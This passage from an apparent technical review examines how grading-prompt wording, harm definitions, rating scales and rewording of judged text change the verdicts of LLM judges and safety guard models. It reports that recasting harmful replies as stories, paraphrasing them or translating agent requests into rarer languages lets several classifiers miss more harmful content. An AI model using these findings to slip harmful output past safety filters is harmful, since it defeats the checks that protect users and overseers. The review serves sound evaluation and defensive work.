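The effect of changing the prompt varied widely across HarmBench's seven categories of request. The last column below gives the most that each category could have added to the swing in the overall rate, with all six models pooled.

| Category | Requests | Swing within category (points) | Largest possible contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 39.6 | 9.9 |
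| Misinformation | 65 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| General harm | 22 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last column follows from how the overall rate is built. Leaving aside the few unreadable verdicts, the change in the overall rate between two prompts is

$$\Delta = \sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{400}\,\Delta_c$$

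where $n_c$ is the number of requests in category $c$ and $\Delta_c$ is the change in that category's harmful rate. No $\Delta_c$ can be larger than the category's swing. Copyright can therefore contribute at most 100/400 × 39.6 = 9.9 points, and the other six categories together at most about 2.7.

Averaged over the six models, Zhang's overall rate rises from 5.7% under the most lenient prompt to 17.6% under the strictest, a difference of 11.9 points. If the other categories account for at most 2.7 of those points, copyright accounts for at least 9.2, or more than three quarters. The average rate on the 300 requests unrelated to copyright can't have changed by more than about 3.5 points.

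This calculation averages over the models, and a single model could behave differently. DeepSeek's swing of 24.2 points is about 97 of its 400 replies. Copyright has only 100 requests, so it could explain the whole swing only if nearly every one of those verdicts changed. Verdicts on some of DeepSeek's replies in other categories probably changed too. Zhang doesn't break the results down by both model and category, so the split is unknown.

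Zhang attributes the copyright result to ambiguous replies, such as paraphrases of protected text, but the definition of harm seems at least as likely a cause. HarmBench's copyright requests ask a model to reproduce protected text, such as song lyrics or a passage from a book. On a literal reading of the definition, a reply that recites the lyrics is harmless because it does what the user asked without providing "specific, actionable information" that enables the behaviour. On a looser reading, any reply that complies is harmful, perhaps including one that gives a summary or invents some lyrics. A slight shift in the judge's reading would therefore change its verdict on a large share of the category at once.

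For copyright, *HarmBench* compares hashes of the reply with hashes of the protected work instead of using an LLM judge, so a reply counts as a successful attack only if it reproduces the text. The largest swing in Zhang's study therefore affects people who run one LLM judge over all 400 requests, but not those who follow the *HarmBench* procedure. Zhang's result is strong evidence against using one definition for unlike harms, but much weaker evidence that rewording has large effects on judgements about weapons or cybercrime.

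### Toxicity ratings checked against people

The main strength of a later experiment is that it includes the missing human labels, though it concerns toxic sentences and not replies to harmful requests. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten recent models with three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales, for a total of 120 judge designs. Each design rated 521 sentences for toxicity. Fifteen people had also rated each sentence from 1 (not at all toxic) to 7 (very toxic), and the researchers converted every judge's score to the same range. A judge's bias is its average score minus the people's average.

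The biases were mostly small. On toxicity, they averaged 0.16 points, ignoring direction, though about a third of designs were off by more than 0.2. (The paper's headline figure of 0.11 also includes an easier sentiment task.) Errors on single sentences were larger, averaging 0.61 points, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the bias. The people also disagreed somewhat on toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, as with kappa.

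The researchers varied one design choice at a time and measured how much the bias changed. The table gives the results for toxicity in points on the 7-point scale, first with all four scales and then without the one that ran from −3 to 3.

| Choice varied | Average shift | Largest shift | Average without −3 to 3 | Largest without −3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
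| Prompt detail | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Model | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the choice of model matters most across their tasks. For toxicity, this holds only when the −3 to 3 scale is excluded. With all four scales included, the choice of scale had the largest average effect and the largest single effect.

Judges using the −3 to 3 scale overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average. A harmless sentence, such as a remark about the weather, should get −3, but the zero in the middle of the scale looks like "neutral". Even a score of −2 overrates the sentence by a full point. Long prompts that described what the scores meant mostly corrected this. Removing the scale reduced the average bias only from 0.12 to 0.11 with the long prompts, compared with a drop from 0.21 to 0.14 with the shortest ones. As with copyright, the effect was largest where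 the instructions didn't explain what a label meant.

These results don't really contradict Zhang's, because the two studies measured different things. Vaugrante and Hagendorff never paraphrased a prompt while keeping its level of detail the same, so their study has no direct counterpart to the difference between Zhang's v2 and v3. They also measured average ratings, and even a small shift in ratings can change many verdicts if many texts score near the threshold.

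Their sentences were also milder and tidier than real replies, because Grok 4.1 wrote them and the researchers removed the most toxic ones to protect the raters. The good average agreement is therefore weak evidence of how LLM judges handle the worst abuse or long replies with mixed content.

The comparison with older classifiers also needs care, because converting their scores to the 1–7 scale exaggerates the LLM judges' advantage. Perspective and Detoxify, an open-source classifier, output something closer to a probability that a text is toxic, and rescaling it from 0–1 to 1–7 doesn't make it a rating of how toxic the text is. The paper presents it as a clear win for LLM judges that Perspective underrated toxicity by 0.82 points and Detoxify by 1.03. The judges may well be better, since the older classifiers' errors on single sentences (0.97 and 1.31 points) were also larger than theirs.

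The ranking of the judges changed with the prompt and scale. Each of six models ranked first for agreement with people under at least one of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale. GLM-5.3 ranked first under four and ninth under two. A team that compares several judge models with a single prompt could easily pick the wrong one, although the differences were so small that its choice might be nearly as good. Averaging three judges built on different models, whose prompts and scales could also differ, lowered the toxicity bias by 35%.

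#### A separate task: marking answers right or wrong

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the ten models mark 600 answers to difficult exam questions, with the correct answer in the prompt. The judges were right 96.5% of the time, and the amount of detail in the prompt hardly changed that. For most items, the researchers took the judges' own majority verdict as the truth, which tends to raise the figure. The exercise did not test how well the judges recognise harm.

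The paper shows that a prompt can change the kind of errors a judge makes while accuracy stays almost the same. It defines leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer, and this fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompts to 52.4% with the longest. Wrongly accepted answers fell from about 330 to 249, while wrongly rejected ones rose from about 76 to 226. Each count is out of 12,000 verdicts, so accuracy barely changed. A harm classifier could change in the same way, making fewer misses and more false alarms, and a tester who looked only at accuracy wouldn't notice.

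### Disagreement between prompts and between people

Zhang's copyright result and the higher error on toxicity than on sentiment both suggest that prompts matter most for texts that are hard to judge. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tests this directly. It runs 64 variants of a prompt on texts that three people had labelled, and scores each text from 0, if all 64 variants give the same label, to 0.5, if they split evenly. The variants often disagreed more on texts that the people had labelled differently, but the strength and direction of this relationship varied between models.

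Some disagreement between prompts may reflect real ambiguity in the text, which rewording the prompt can't remove. If three careful readers can't agree on whether a text is harmful, a prompt that leads the judge to give the same answer every time hides that ambiguity by consistently favoring one reading.

### Earlier evidence on prompt features

Researchers had seen that prompt design could greatly affect toxicity labelling before LLM judges were common in safety benchmarks. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, had three models from 2023 label 3,480 social media comments as toxic or not. They built 16 prompts from four yes-or-no choices: whether to include a definition of toxicity, ask for a numerical score instead of a label, ask for an explanation, and shorten the prompt. The table gives the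 percentage of comments that each model labelled correctly, averaged over the other choices.

| | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | PaLM 2 | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a definition | 73.1 | 81.1 | 24.2 |
| Without a definition | 69.5 | 82.7 | 31.4 |
| Asked for a label | 74.0 | 85.1 | 17.7 |
| Asked for a score | 68.6 | 78.8 | 37.7 |
| Full-length prompt | 73.4 | 85.4 | 31.9 |
| Shortened prompt | 69.2 | 78.5 | 23.7 |

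Adding a definition to the instructions helped ChatGPT and slightly hurt PaLM 2. Asking for a score hurt both but helped Falcon-7B a great deal. Shortening the instructions was the only change that hurt all three models. Asking for an explanation barely changed ChatGPT's accuracy, but it raised the share of comments that Falcon-7B classified as toxic from 78.4% to 91.6%.

None of these accuracies is impressive. A classifier that always answered "not toxic" would have scored 82.9%, because the human labels marked 2,885 of the comments as harmless. That is well above ChatGPT and Falcon-7B and about level with PaLM 2's average. Current models are far better, and Atreja and colleagues warned against applying their results even to other models of the time. The finding that still matters is that the effect of a prompt feature depended on the model, so general advice such as "always include a definition"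 is unsafe to follow without testing it.

The shortened prompts come closest to a pure rewording. GPT-3 wrote them, cutting about half the words, and the researchers checked each one by hand to make sure no information was lost. Even so, one short prompt changed the task. With the full-length version, the classifier has to give the probability that a text is toxic, but with the short version it has to give the text's "toxicity level". A mildly rude comment can be almost certainly toxic but only slightly so. Changes in meaning like this may account for some of the lost accuracy.

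### A new definition is a new question

In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested the effect of deliberately changing the definition of hate speech. They collected 20 definitions from research papers, social networks, official bodies and chatbots, and broke them down into 14 elements. They then built new definitions from these elements, wording each element the same way every time. Three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Flan-T5-XL) applied the definitions to 3,901 texts from each of three datasets, one of which was HateCheck.

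Two of the added clauses pull in opposite directions. The implicit-hate clause tells the model that hate speech can be indirect and use irony, stereotypes or misinformation. The exceptions clause excludes attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions, even offensive ones. Here are the error rates on two groups of HateCheck cases, harmless texts that resemble hate speech and hateful texts in less direct wording:

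| Clause added | Llama-3, harmless look-alikes | Llama-3, indirect hate | Mistral, harmless look-alikes | Mistral, indirect hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit hate | 67.2% | 0.4% | 28.4% | 15.7% |
| Exceptions | 53.9% | 1.6% | 23.3% | 27.1% |
| Both | 60.3% | 1.6% | 26.0% | 21.8% |

The implicit-hate clause led both models to make fewer misses and more false alarms, and the exceptions clause did the opposite, as the clauses would suggest. Flan-T5 moved the same way by about 2 points. These changes in verdict are warranted and should be distinguished from flips caused by rewording.

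The overall scores are harder to interpret. Melis and colleagues used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts. Mistral's best score on HateCheck, 81.7, came from a definition that listed the protected characteristics, the possible consequences of hate speech and its implicit forms. Almost the same definition gave Llama-3 its worst score, 76.0, compared with 84.8 with no definition. Llama-3 already tended to flag too much and Mistral too little, so a broader definition helped Mistral but made Llama-3 worse. Llama-3's high score without a definition may also mean that it had seen HateCheck in training. Even the definition that a dataset's creators had used wasn't reliably the best choice, since it scored highest in only one of nine combinations of model and dataset in the first round of tests.

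One comparison in the study is between two definitions that are nearly paraphrases. The authors regard one dataset's definition as having the same elements as their own basic definition. On that dataset, a collection of social media posts, Llama-3 scored 74.2 with the original wording and 70.7 with theirs. The other two models' scores differed by about 1 point or less between the two wordings. But the original also mentions "actual or perceived" characteristics, which the basic definition leaves out, so some of Llama-3's 3.5-point difference may come from a change in meaning.

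Differences of a point or two mean little here, because the models often gave different answers to the same prompt. Melis and colleagues ran each prompt three times. On HateCheck, Mistral gave the same answer all three times for 96–97% of texts and Llama-3 for 91–95%, but Flan-T5 did so for only 70–77%. Flan-T5's scores with the various definitions differ by less than 2 points, while its answers for about a quarter of the texts changed between runs of the same prompt.

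### Writing and testing a grading prompt

The definition of harm deserves the most work. In Hu and colleagues' test, the original prompt asked whether a reply was harmful by "standard LLM safety guidelines", and the paraphrase asked whether it violated "typical LLM safety policies". Neither phrase refers to a standard anyone can look up, so the judge is left to supply its own. A usable definition specifies how to classify disputed cases. For copyright, it could state how much reproduced text counts as harmful, and whether summaries and invented lyrics count. Harms as different as lyrics and nerve agents need separate definitions. Where a simple program can check for the harm, as with reproduced text, it is better not to use an LLM judge. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, explicit classification rules raised agreement with people more than any other feature, but only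 by about 3 percentage points. A role instruction added about 1 point, so a persona deserves little thought.

The operator should fix the output format early. A plain label is the safest default if the operator needs only a verdict. If a score is necessary, the lowest number should mean "no harm", and the prompt should define the other numbers. The operator should also fix the number of texts per request, since judging texts in batches is one of the design choices that *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) examines. The published prompt should include all of this, along with the user message and the exact model version.

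Once the definition is settled, the author can vary the words around it, but two versions aren't enough. If Zhang had written only v1 and v2, the largest swing from surface wording would have been 11.5 points for DeepSeek instead of 20.1, and the average over the six models 5.7 instead of 10.8. It helps to have someone else write several of the versions, and to write them all before looking at any results, because an author who sees the harmful rates may be tempted to keep the wordings whose results agree. The author also needs to compare each version with the definition line by line to catch changes such as "probability" becoming "level".

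Evaluators should then split the results by category before looking at the total. A large swing in one category usually means that the definition doesn't fit that category, and that part of the definition needs rewriting. A similar swing in every category suggests that the prompts differ in general strictness.

The test should also include some edits to the definition of harm. For example, adding an exceptions clause should change the verdicts only on texts that the exception covers. If no verdicts change, the classifier may be applying a built-in notion of harm instead of the definition in the prompt. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) investigates this problem for toxicity.

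Choosing between prompts requires human labels. The most informative texts to label are those on which the prompts disagree, because the others can't show which prompt is more accurate. People should also label a random sample of the texts on which all the prompts agree, since 12 prompts given to one model can all be wrong about the same text. The annotators should work from the same definition as the judge. If they can't apply it consistently, the definition needs rewriting before anyone tries another paraphrase.

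## Rewording the text that is judged

An operator can choose one grading prompt, but users and chatbots write in many different ways. Published results differ on how much this variation changes classifiers' verdicts. In an experiment by Eiras and colleagues, one classifier missed three times as many harmful replies when they were rewritten as stories as it did in the original wording. Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded users' requests in English and found almost no effect on most of the models they tested.

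### Lists, news reports and stories

Eiras and colleagues had Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter language model, rewrite their 100 chatbot replies as bulleted lists, formal news reports and stories. They told it to keep the meaning, keywords and information. New human labels for the rewritten replies matched the old ones for all the lists and stories and for 99 of the news reports.

The table converts the published error rates to counts. Each cell gives the misses among 50 harmful replies, then the false alarms among 50 harmless ones.

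| Classifier | Original | List | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 6, 11 | 7, 8 | 12, 10 | 18, 7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25, 5 | 24, 5 | 26, 4 | 35, 2 |
| WildGuard | 1, 6 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 6, 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2, 6 | 1, 6 | 2, 8 | 1, 9 |

On stories, the false negative rate of HarmBench's classifier rose from 0.12 to 0.36, and ShieldGemma's rose from 0.50 to 0.70. WildGuard's rose by 0.10, from 0.02 to 0.12. (The paper's text gives the rise as 0.12, but its table shows that 0.12 is the final rate.) All three also raised fewer false alarms, so the story form made them more lenient overall, much as a higher threshold would. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter.

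These shifts would distort a benchmark. With HarmBench's classifier, the harmful rate would be 55% for the original replies and 39% for the same replies rewritten as stories. With Llama Guard 3, it would rise from 54% to 58%. Depending on the classifier, a chatbot that often answers with stories could therefore look safer than one that gives the same information plainly.

The paper doesn't report flip rates, but HarmBench's classifier made 12 more misses and 4 fewer false alarms on stories, so at least 16 of its 100 verdicts changed. The true number could be higher, since opposite flips cancel out in these counts.

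Eiras and colleagues left out error bars because they ran the classifiers at temperature zero. That setting addresses randomness between runs, but not the uncertainty from using only 50 harmful replies. If no reply went from missed to caught, the 12 extra misses by HarmBench's classifier would give p = 0.0005 on McNemar's exact test. Even in this best case, WildGuard's five extra misses would give p = 0.06, so on their own they could be chance. The gains on lists are smaller still and don't show that lists help a classifier.

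It is harder to tell whether the stories kept the content. In the paper's example, a general reply about how terrorists might infiltrate a government agency becomes a story about a soft-spoken stranger who claims to have forgotten a password. The methods are still there, but the text now describes characters, and a reader might find it less useful as advice. According to the human labels, the stories did keep the content, but the paper refers to "the human annotator", so the labels may come from one person. Their near-perfect agreement with the earlier majority labels also suggests that most of the replies were clear cases. The drop on stories is therefore good evidence about HarmBench's classifier and ShieldGemma, but only suggestive evidence about the other two.

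### Paraphrases and confident verdicts

Pinneri and Louizos also reworded replies, but they asked for ordinary paraphrases and sorted the results by the classifier's original confidence. They tested six guard models on replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset of subtle hate speech. They call a reply clearly unsafe if its original probability of being safe was at most 0.25, clearly safe if it was at least 0.75, and ambiguous in between. The table gives the any-paraphrase flip rate in percent. The last column comes from a separate test in which the paraphrases imitated Shakespeare, legal prose, melodrama and pirates.

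| Guard model | Clearly unsafe | Ambiguous | Clearly safe | Clearly safe, exaggerated styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 | 6.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 | 13.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 | 18.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 | 49.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 | 9.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 | 11.5 |

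Ordinary paraphrasing almost never changed a confident "safe" verdict, but 36–75% of confident "unsafe" verdicts flipped for at least one paraphrase. If that held in general, rephrasing a harmful reply would give it a good chance of getting through a filter.

There is reason to doubt the size of the effect, because the clearly unsafe band may have held very few replies. The paper doesn't give the number of replies in each band. The rates of 35.7%, 38.9% and 53.1% match 5 of 14, 7 of 18 and 17 of 32. The actual counts could be multiples of these, but if the first is 5 of 14, its 95% interval runs from about 13% to 65%. Granite Guardian 8B's rate in this band fell from 60% with ordinary paraphrases to 20% with the exaggerated styles, which is odd unless a few texts decide the result. Three texts out of five and one out of five would give these rates. By contrast, a rate of 0.06% in the clearly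 safe band requires more than 1,500 replies, even if only one flipped.

This imbalance also makes the paper's average flip rate of 44.5% for Llama Guard 3 8B misleading, because it is the unweighted mean of 50.0%, 83.3% and 0.25%. If most replies were in the clearly safe band, as seems likely, the share of all replies that flipped was far lower.

Another problem is that Qwen 1.5 4B, a small and old model, wrote both the replies and the paraphrases, and its filter missed some changes in meaning. For example, "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" became "They should go back to their own country", and Llama Guard's safety score fell from 0.50 to 0.02. The original describes a legal requirement and the paraphrase is a familiar xenophobic demand, so the lower score seems right. Subtle hate speech is especially hard to test this way because so much of its harm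 lies in the choice of words.

Some of the flips may also correct false alarms. Suppose that most of the replies were harmless and a few scored as clearly unsafe only because of one word. A paraphrase would often remove that word, and the score would fall. These flips would still reveal a fault in the classifier, but the fault would be in the original score. Without human labels for these replies, nobody can tell how many of the flips made the classifier miss a harmful reply.

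Some of the paper's better evidence comes from a smaller set of refusals written and checked by hand. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 19 of these after many different requests, and each score was compared with that of a standard refusal. Every refusal had an average safety score above 0.95, but for 12 of the 19, the score differed from the standard refusal's by more than 0.9 after at least one request. A refusal such as "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" is harmless after any request, so a gap that large is an error. These failures look rare but severe, and averages over many requests hide them.

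The exaggerated styles raised the flip rate among clearly safe replies from under 1% to between 6% and 49%. Some of these flips may again be due to lost meaning, since a 4-billion-parameter model is likely to make things up when it writes pirate talk. Even so, a classifier that passes a test with mild paraphrases can fail on text in a style very different from what it usually receives.

### Reworded requests to AI agents

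Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested a different kind of classifier, a guard that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks it if it looks unsafe. The agent carries out tasks with tools such as email or online banking. The guard reads the user's request, what the agent has done so far and the proposed action. Their benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, contains 1,220 labelled steps, 352 of them unsafe. Only the user's request changes between versions, so the proposed action stays exactly the same.

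They reworded each request in English in six ways: with typos, with different vocabulary, tersely, in long polite sentences, casually, and once by hand. They also translated it into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. A rewording was valid only if a competent assistant would have to take exactly the same actions on the same objects, under the same conditions and with the same permissions. Two language models from different developers checked the versions, and a person read every English, German, French and Turkish one.

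The table gives results for 11 of the 19 guards. The noise floor is the flip rate for changes in spacing, and the last two columns give the average flip rate above that floor, in percentage points.

| Guard | Noise floor (%) | English rewording | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.7 | 0.6 | – |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 4.2 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
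| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 3.8 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B (purpose-built) | 4.5 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Safiron 8B (purpose-built) | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| AgentDoG 4B (purpose-built) | 2.4 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| ShieldAgent 7B (purpose-built) | 1.6 | 3.5 | 7.7 |

Averaged over six rewordings, the effect of English rewording was at most 1.4 points above the noise floor for every general-purpose model. Some individual rewordings had larger effects. Long polite requests moved Nemotron 3 Nano 4B by 2.3 points, and handwritten versions moved ShieldAgent by 5.5.

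A flip rate above noise can also hide a shift toward blocking more or fewer steps. The polite wording lowered Nemotron 3 Nano 4B's false positive rate by 4.8 points, so the model blocked about 42 fewer of the 868 safe steps. The same wording raised Qwen 3.5 9B's false positive rate by 3.0 points. The paper's appendix says that English rewording "does not change what guards decide beyond their own noise", which is fair for the large models but too strong for the small ones.

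Gemini's verdicts were perfectly stable under rewording because they didn't depend on the user's request. When the researchers removed the request from its input, Gemini gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. In about 60% of the steps, the agent's own notes repeat most of the request, and the action and its history seem to contain everything a strong guard needs on this benchmark. The result shows that Gemini did the task well, but not how it would respond to rewording in text it needs to reach a verdict.

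The 1,220 steps also come from only 58 distinct requests. The published intervals treat the 589 agent runs as independent, but runs with the same request share the same rewording, so the intervals are probably too narrow, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Translation

Translation flipped more verdicts than English rewording did in every guard whose verdicts changed at all, and rarer languages flipped more. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters (leaving out one that blocked almost nothing), the average flip rate above noise was 1.5 points for French, 2.1 for German, 3.1 for Turkish, 4.2 for Swahili and 4.4 for Amharic. ShieldAgent's verdicts flipped 12.1% of the time in Swahili.

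The kind of error depended partly on the guard's size. Guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more safe actions after translation, and Nemotron 3.5 30B's false positive rate rose by 5.0 points in Amharic. Every statistically significant rise in missed attacks was in a guard below 10 billion parameters. The largest was 7.4 points, for Nemotron Nano 9B in Amharic. ShieldAgent fits neither pattern, since it blocked fewer safe actions in every translated version.

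A few requests account for many of the flips. For one request about Paris hotels, TS-Guard blocked 12% of the steps when the request was in English and 92% when it was in Turkish. Several guards also had trouble with long requests that contained numbered tasks. The average flip rate is therefore a poor predictor of what a particular user will experience, because most users would notice nothing and a few would find nearly every action blocked.

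Translation errors may explain part of the effect for the rarest languages. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic. One checking model initially accepted only 51 of the 58 Amharic versions, and the team corrected four, including one that had turned "highest-rated" into "highly rated". But the researchers read German and Turkish, and Turkish still produced more flips than German, so translation errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

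Translating the judged text seems to have a larger effect. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), GPT-4o labeled replies as harmful or not in their original language and again in a machine translation into English. The labels matched for 72.4–90.1% of the sampled replies, depending on the language and experiment, so 10–28% of verdicts changed. The paper cites agreement between two translation systems as support for the stability of the labels. However, for Igbo and Swahili, GPT-4o's labels for the two English translations of a reply matched only 72.6–90.4% of the time. These labels differed about as often as those for an original and its translation, which suggests that translation errors or the judge's general instability matter as much as the language. Without a noise floor, these causes can't be separated.

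### Why the findings differ

The conflict may arise because rewording matters for replies but not for requests. This is plausible because the harm is in the reply, whereas an agent's guard can often ignore the request. No experiment here reworded both for the same classifier, so this explanation is a conjecture for guards in general. The only direct evidence that the request played no part is for Gemini.

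Changing a reply doesn't always flip many verdicts either. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added commentary to 600 otherwise unchanged replies, altering their tone without adding any claim. This flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, several times their noise floors, but at most 0.6% for the other language-model judges. The commentary was only a sentence or two, a much milder change than turning the whole reply into a story.

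How heavily the text is restyled does seem to matter, and the evidence for this is better because each comparison comes from within a single study. Eiras and colleagues gave the same classifiers the same replies rewritten as lists and as stories, and the stories hurt the classifiers' performance far more. In the tests by Pinneri and Louizos, exaggerated styles caused many more flips among clearly safe replies than ordinary paraphrases did. These comparisons can't fully separate the effect of strange style from that of lost meaning, since a heavier rewrite is more likely to change the content.

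The choice of metric also makes a difference. Each of the six English rewordings flipped between 4.3% and 6.1% of Nemotron 3 Nano 4B's verdicts. The any-paraphrase rate, which is the share of verdicts flipped by at least one rewording, would be 6.1% if these flips overlapped as much as possible and 30.7% if they didn't overlap at all. So the data behind a headline figure of 1.4 points could also support an any-paraphrase rate several times as high. This helps to explain the high figures from Pinneri and Louizos, but not the story result, which compares each reply with a single rewrite.

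Correcting for noise changes the results a lot for some models. English rewording flipped 12.4–14.9% of gpt-oss-120b's verdicts, but changes in spacing flipped 12.7%. Neither of the 2025 papers measured such a noise floor, though noise is unlikely to have produced the story result. A noise floor of 5% would flip only two or three verdicts among 50 harmful replies, and HarmBench's classifier missed 12 more.

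Larger models were not consistently more stable under rewording. In the tests by Pinneri and Louizos, the smaller version flipped more of its clearly unsafe verdicts in two model families and fewer in the third. In LinguaGuardBench, the five small general-purpose guards moved by an average of about 0.8 points under English rewording, not much more than the larger ones. Size mattered more for translation. The classifiers in the two earlier papers all date from 2024, and most of those in LinguaGuardBench are newer. Newer models may well be more stable, but that is still a guess because nobody ran the old and new ones on the same reworded texts.

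Specialised training may matter more. In both earlier papers, the rewording tests covered only models fine-tuned for safety. The 1.4-point limit applies to general-purpose models, while the four purpose-built guards moved by an average of 2.0 points and ShieldAgent by 3.5. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the purpose-built guards used their own prompts and three of them judged the whole record of the agent's work instead of one step. Zhou and colleagues also found OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard to be very stable, so a safety model need not be fragile.

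Both 2025 papers test Llama Guard 3 8B, so comparing their results helps check all of these explanations. Eiras and colleagues found that it caught 48 of the 50 harmful replies in their original wording and missed one, two and one of the 50 in the three new styles. At most 4 of the 48, or 8%, therefore flipped to "safe" in any of the styles. Pinneri and Louizos report that half of its clearly unsafe verdicts flipped. Both teams used the same model and reworded replies, and neither corrected for noise. The remaining explanations are the texts, the quality and number of the paraphrases, and chance in a small band. Most likely, replies to openly harmful requests remain recognisable after rewriting, while remarks about social groups can become harmless or hateful with a few changed words. A classifier's results on one kind of harm are therefore a poor guide to how it will behave on another.

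### Choosing rewordings that match real use

The right rewordings to test depend on whether a user or a chatbot writes the text. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests the models that score replies during chatbot training, changes prompts and replies in different ways. To users' prompts, it adds changes such as stray spaces around punctuation, quotation marks for emphasis, and irrelevant usernames and links. For replies, it uses variations in style typical of language models. The same division works for harmful-content classifiers. Typos are a sensible test of a filter on users' messages, but chatbots rarely make them, so lists, headings and changes of tone are better tests of a filter on replies.

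Tools can supply many of these variations. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that rewrites a text in a formal, casual, academic, legal or childlike register, in the voice of an invented persona, or by translating it into another language and back. It can add typos using either fixed rules or a model, since models may react differently to the two. Having so many options makes it easy to test every style, including ones that are barely relevant to the application, such as pirate speech for a bank's customer service. Unusual styles are still useful as a stress test, with their results kept out of the estimate for normal use.

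For that estimate, the operator needs to know how common each style is. If $w_s$ is the share of harmful replies written in style $s$, the false negative rate in use is

$$\text{FNR}_{use} = \sum_s w_s \, \text{FNR}_s$$

Suppose HarmBench's classifier misses 36% of harmful stories and 12% of other harmful replies. If 5% of the harmful replies are stories, it misses 13.2% overall. On a fiction-writing app where 60% are stories, it misses 26.4%, so a weakness that is minor in the first case is serious on the app. When the share of each style is unknown, publishing a separate miss rate for each style is better than assuming that all are equally common.

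The weighted average shouldn't be the only result reported, because it can hide unfair treatment of a small group. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared ratings of texts in African American Vernacular English and Standard American English. Of 19 models, 18 rated the African American Vernacular English texts as more toxic. The average gap in toxicity ratings was 0.09 points, compared with 0.77 for ratings of how professional the texts sounded, but even a small gap can change the verdict on a text near the threshold. Speakers of the dialect should write the test versions, because a language model's imitation may exaggerate the features that trigger the classifier.

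Rewordings by people are useful in general English too. The handwritten requests in LinguaGuardBench caused more flips in ShieldAgent (7.1%) than any of the model-written styles (at most 6.7%). The difference is small, but it suggests that a set written entirely by one language model could miss some important variation. Someone who reads the language should check each translation, especially for lost conditions and superlatives.

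The operator should choose the original texts as carefully as the styles, because plainly harmless texts rarely flip. The operator can score a large sample with the classifier, then draw a few hundred texts from each band of scores, including texts it confidently classifies as harmful. Weighting each band by its share of the traffic gives the overall flip rate, and the rate for each band shows where the classifier is unstable. The sample should also include long requests with several parts, where translation had much of its effect on the classifier. With a fixed budget, new originals usually tell the operator more than extra paraphrases of the old ones, since twenty versions of one request reveal little about any other request.

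## Finding the cause of a flip and reducing flips

A flip rate measures how often verdicts change but doesn't identify the cause, and a fix for one cause may not help with another. Four possible causes are consistent with the experiments so far.

| Cause | Typical sign | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| The score is near the threshold | Trivial edits flip the same texts, in both directions | Human review of a band of scores |
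| The policy doesn't settle the case | Careful readers and models from different developers also disagree | A new ruling in the policy |
| The classifier relies on surface cues, such as tone or an apology | Clear texts flip, mostly in one direction, and repeats give the same result | Consistency training, or a rubric limited to content |
| A learned idea of harm outweighs the policy | Verdicts stay the same when the policy changes | Neutral labels, or a different model |

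The last cause mostly produces missing flips, so a test that uses only paraphrases won't reveal it.

### Telling the causes apart

The first thing to check is the original score, because if it was close to the threshold, the wording of the edit explains little about the flip. If an LLM judge returns no score, the tester can run the original prompt ten times. A six-to-four split in the verdicts means much the same as a score near 0.5.

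Surface cues can also flip texts that should score far from the threshold. In an example from Pinneri and Louizos, a guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 probability of being safe, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", only 0.41. The second lacks the apology and contains the word "unsafe", so either difference could be the cue. Scoring a refusal that contains both the apology and the word "unsafe" would help to separate their effects.

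Grading prompts contain surface cues too. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked models to answer (A) to flag a text or (B) to leave it, then swapped the letters. The swap reversed the model's main kind of error, from false alarms to misses or the reverse, in four of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Rewording the policy did so in only one.

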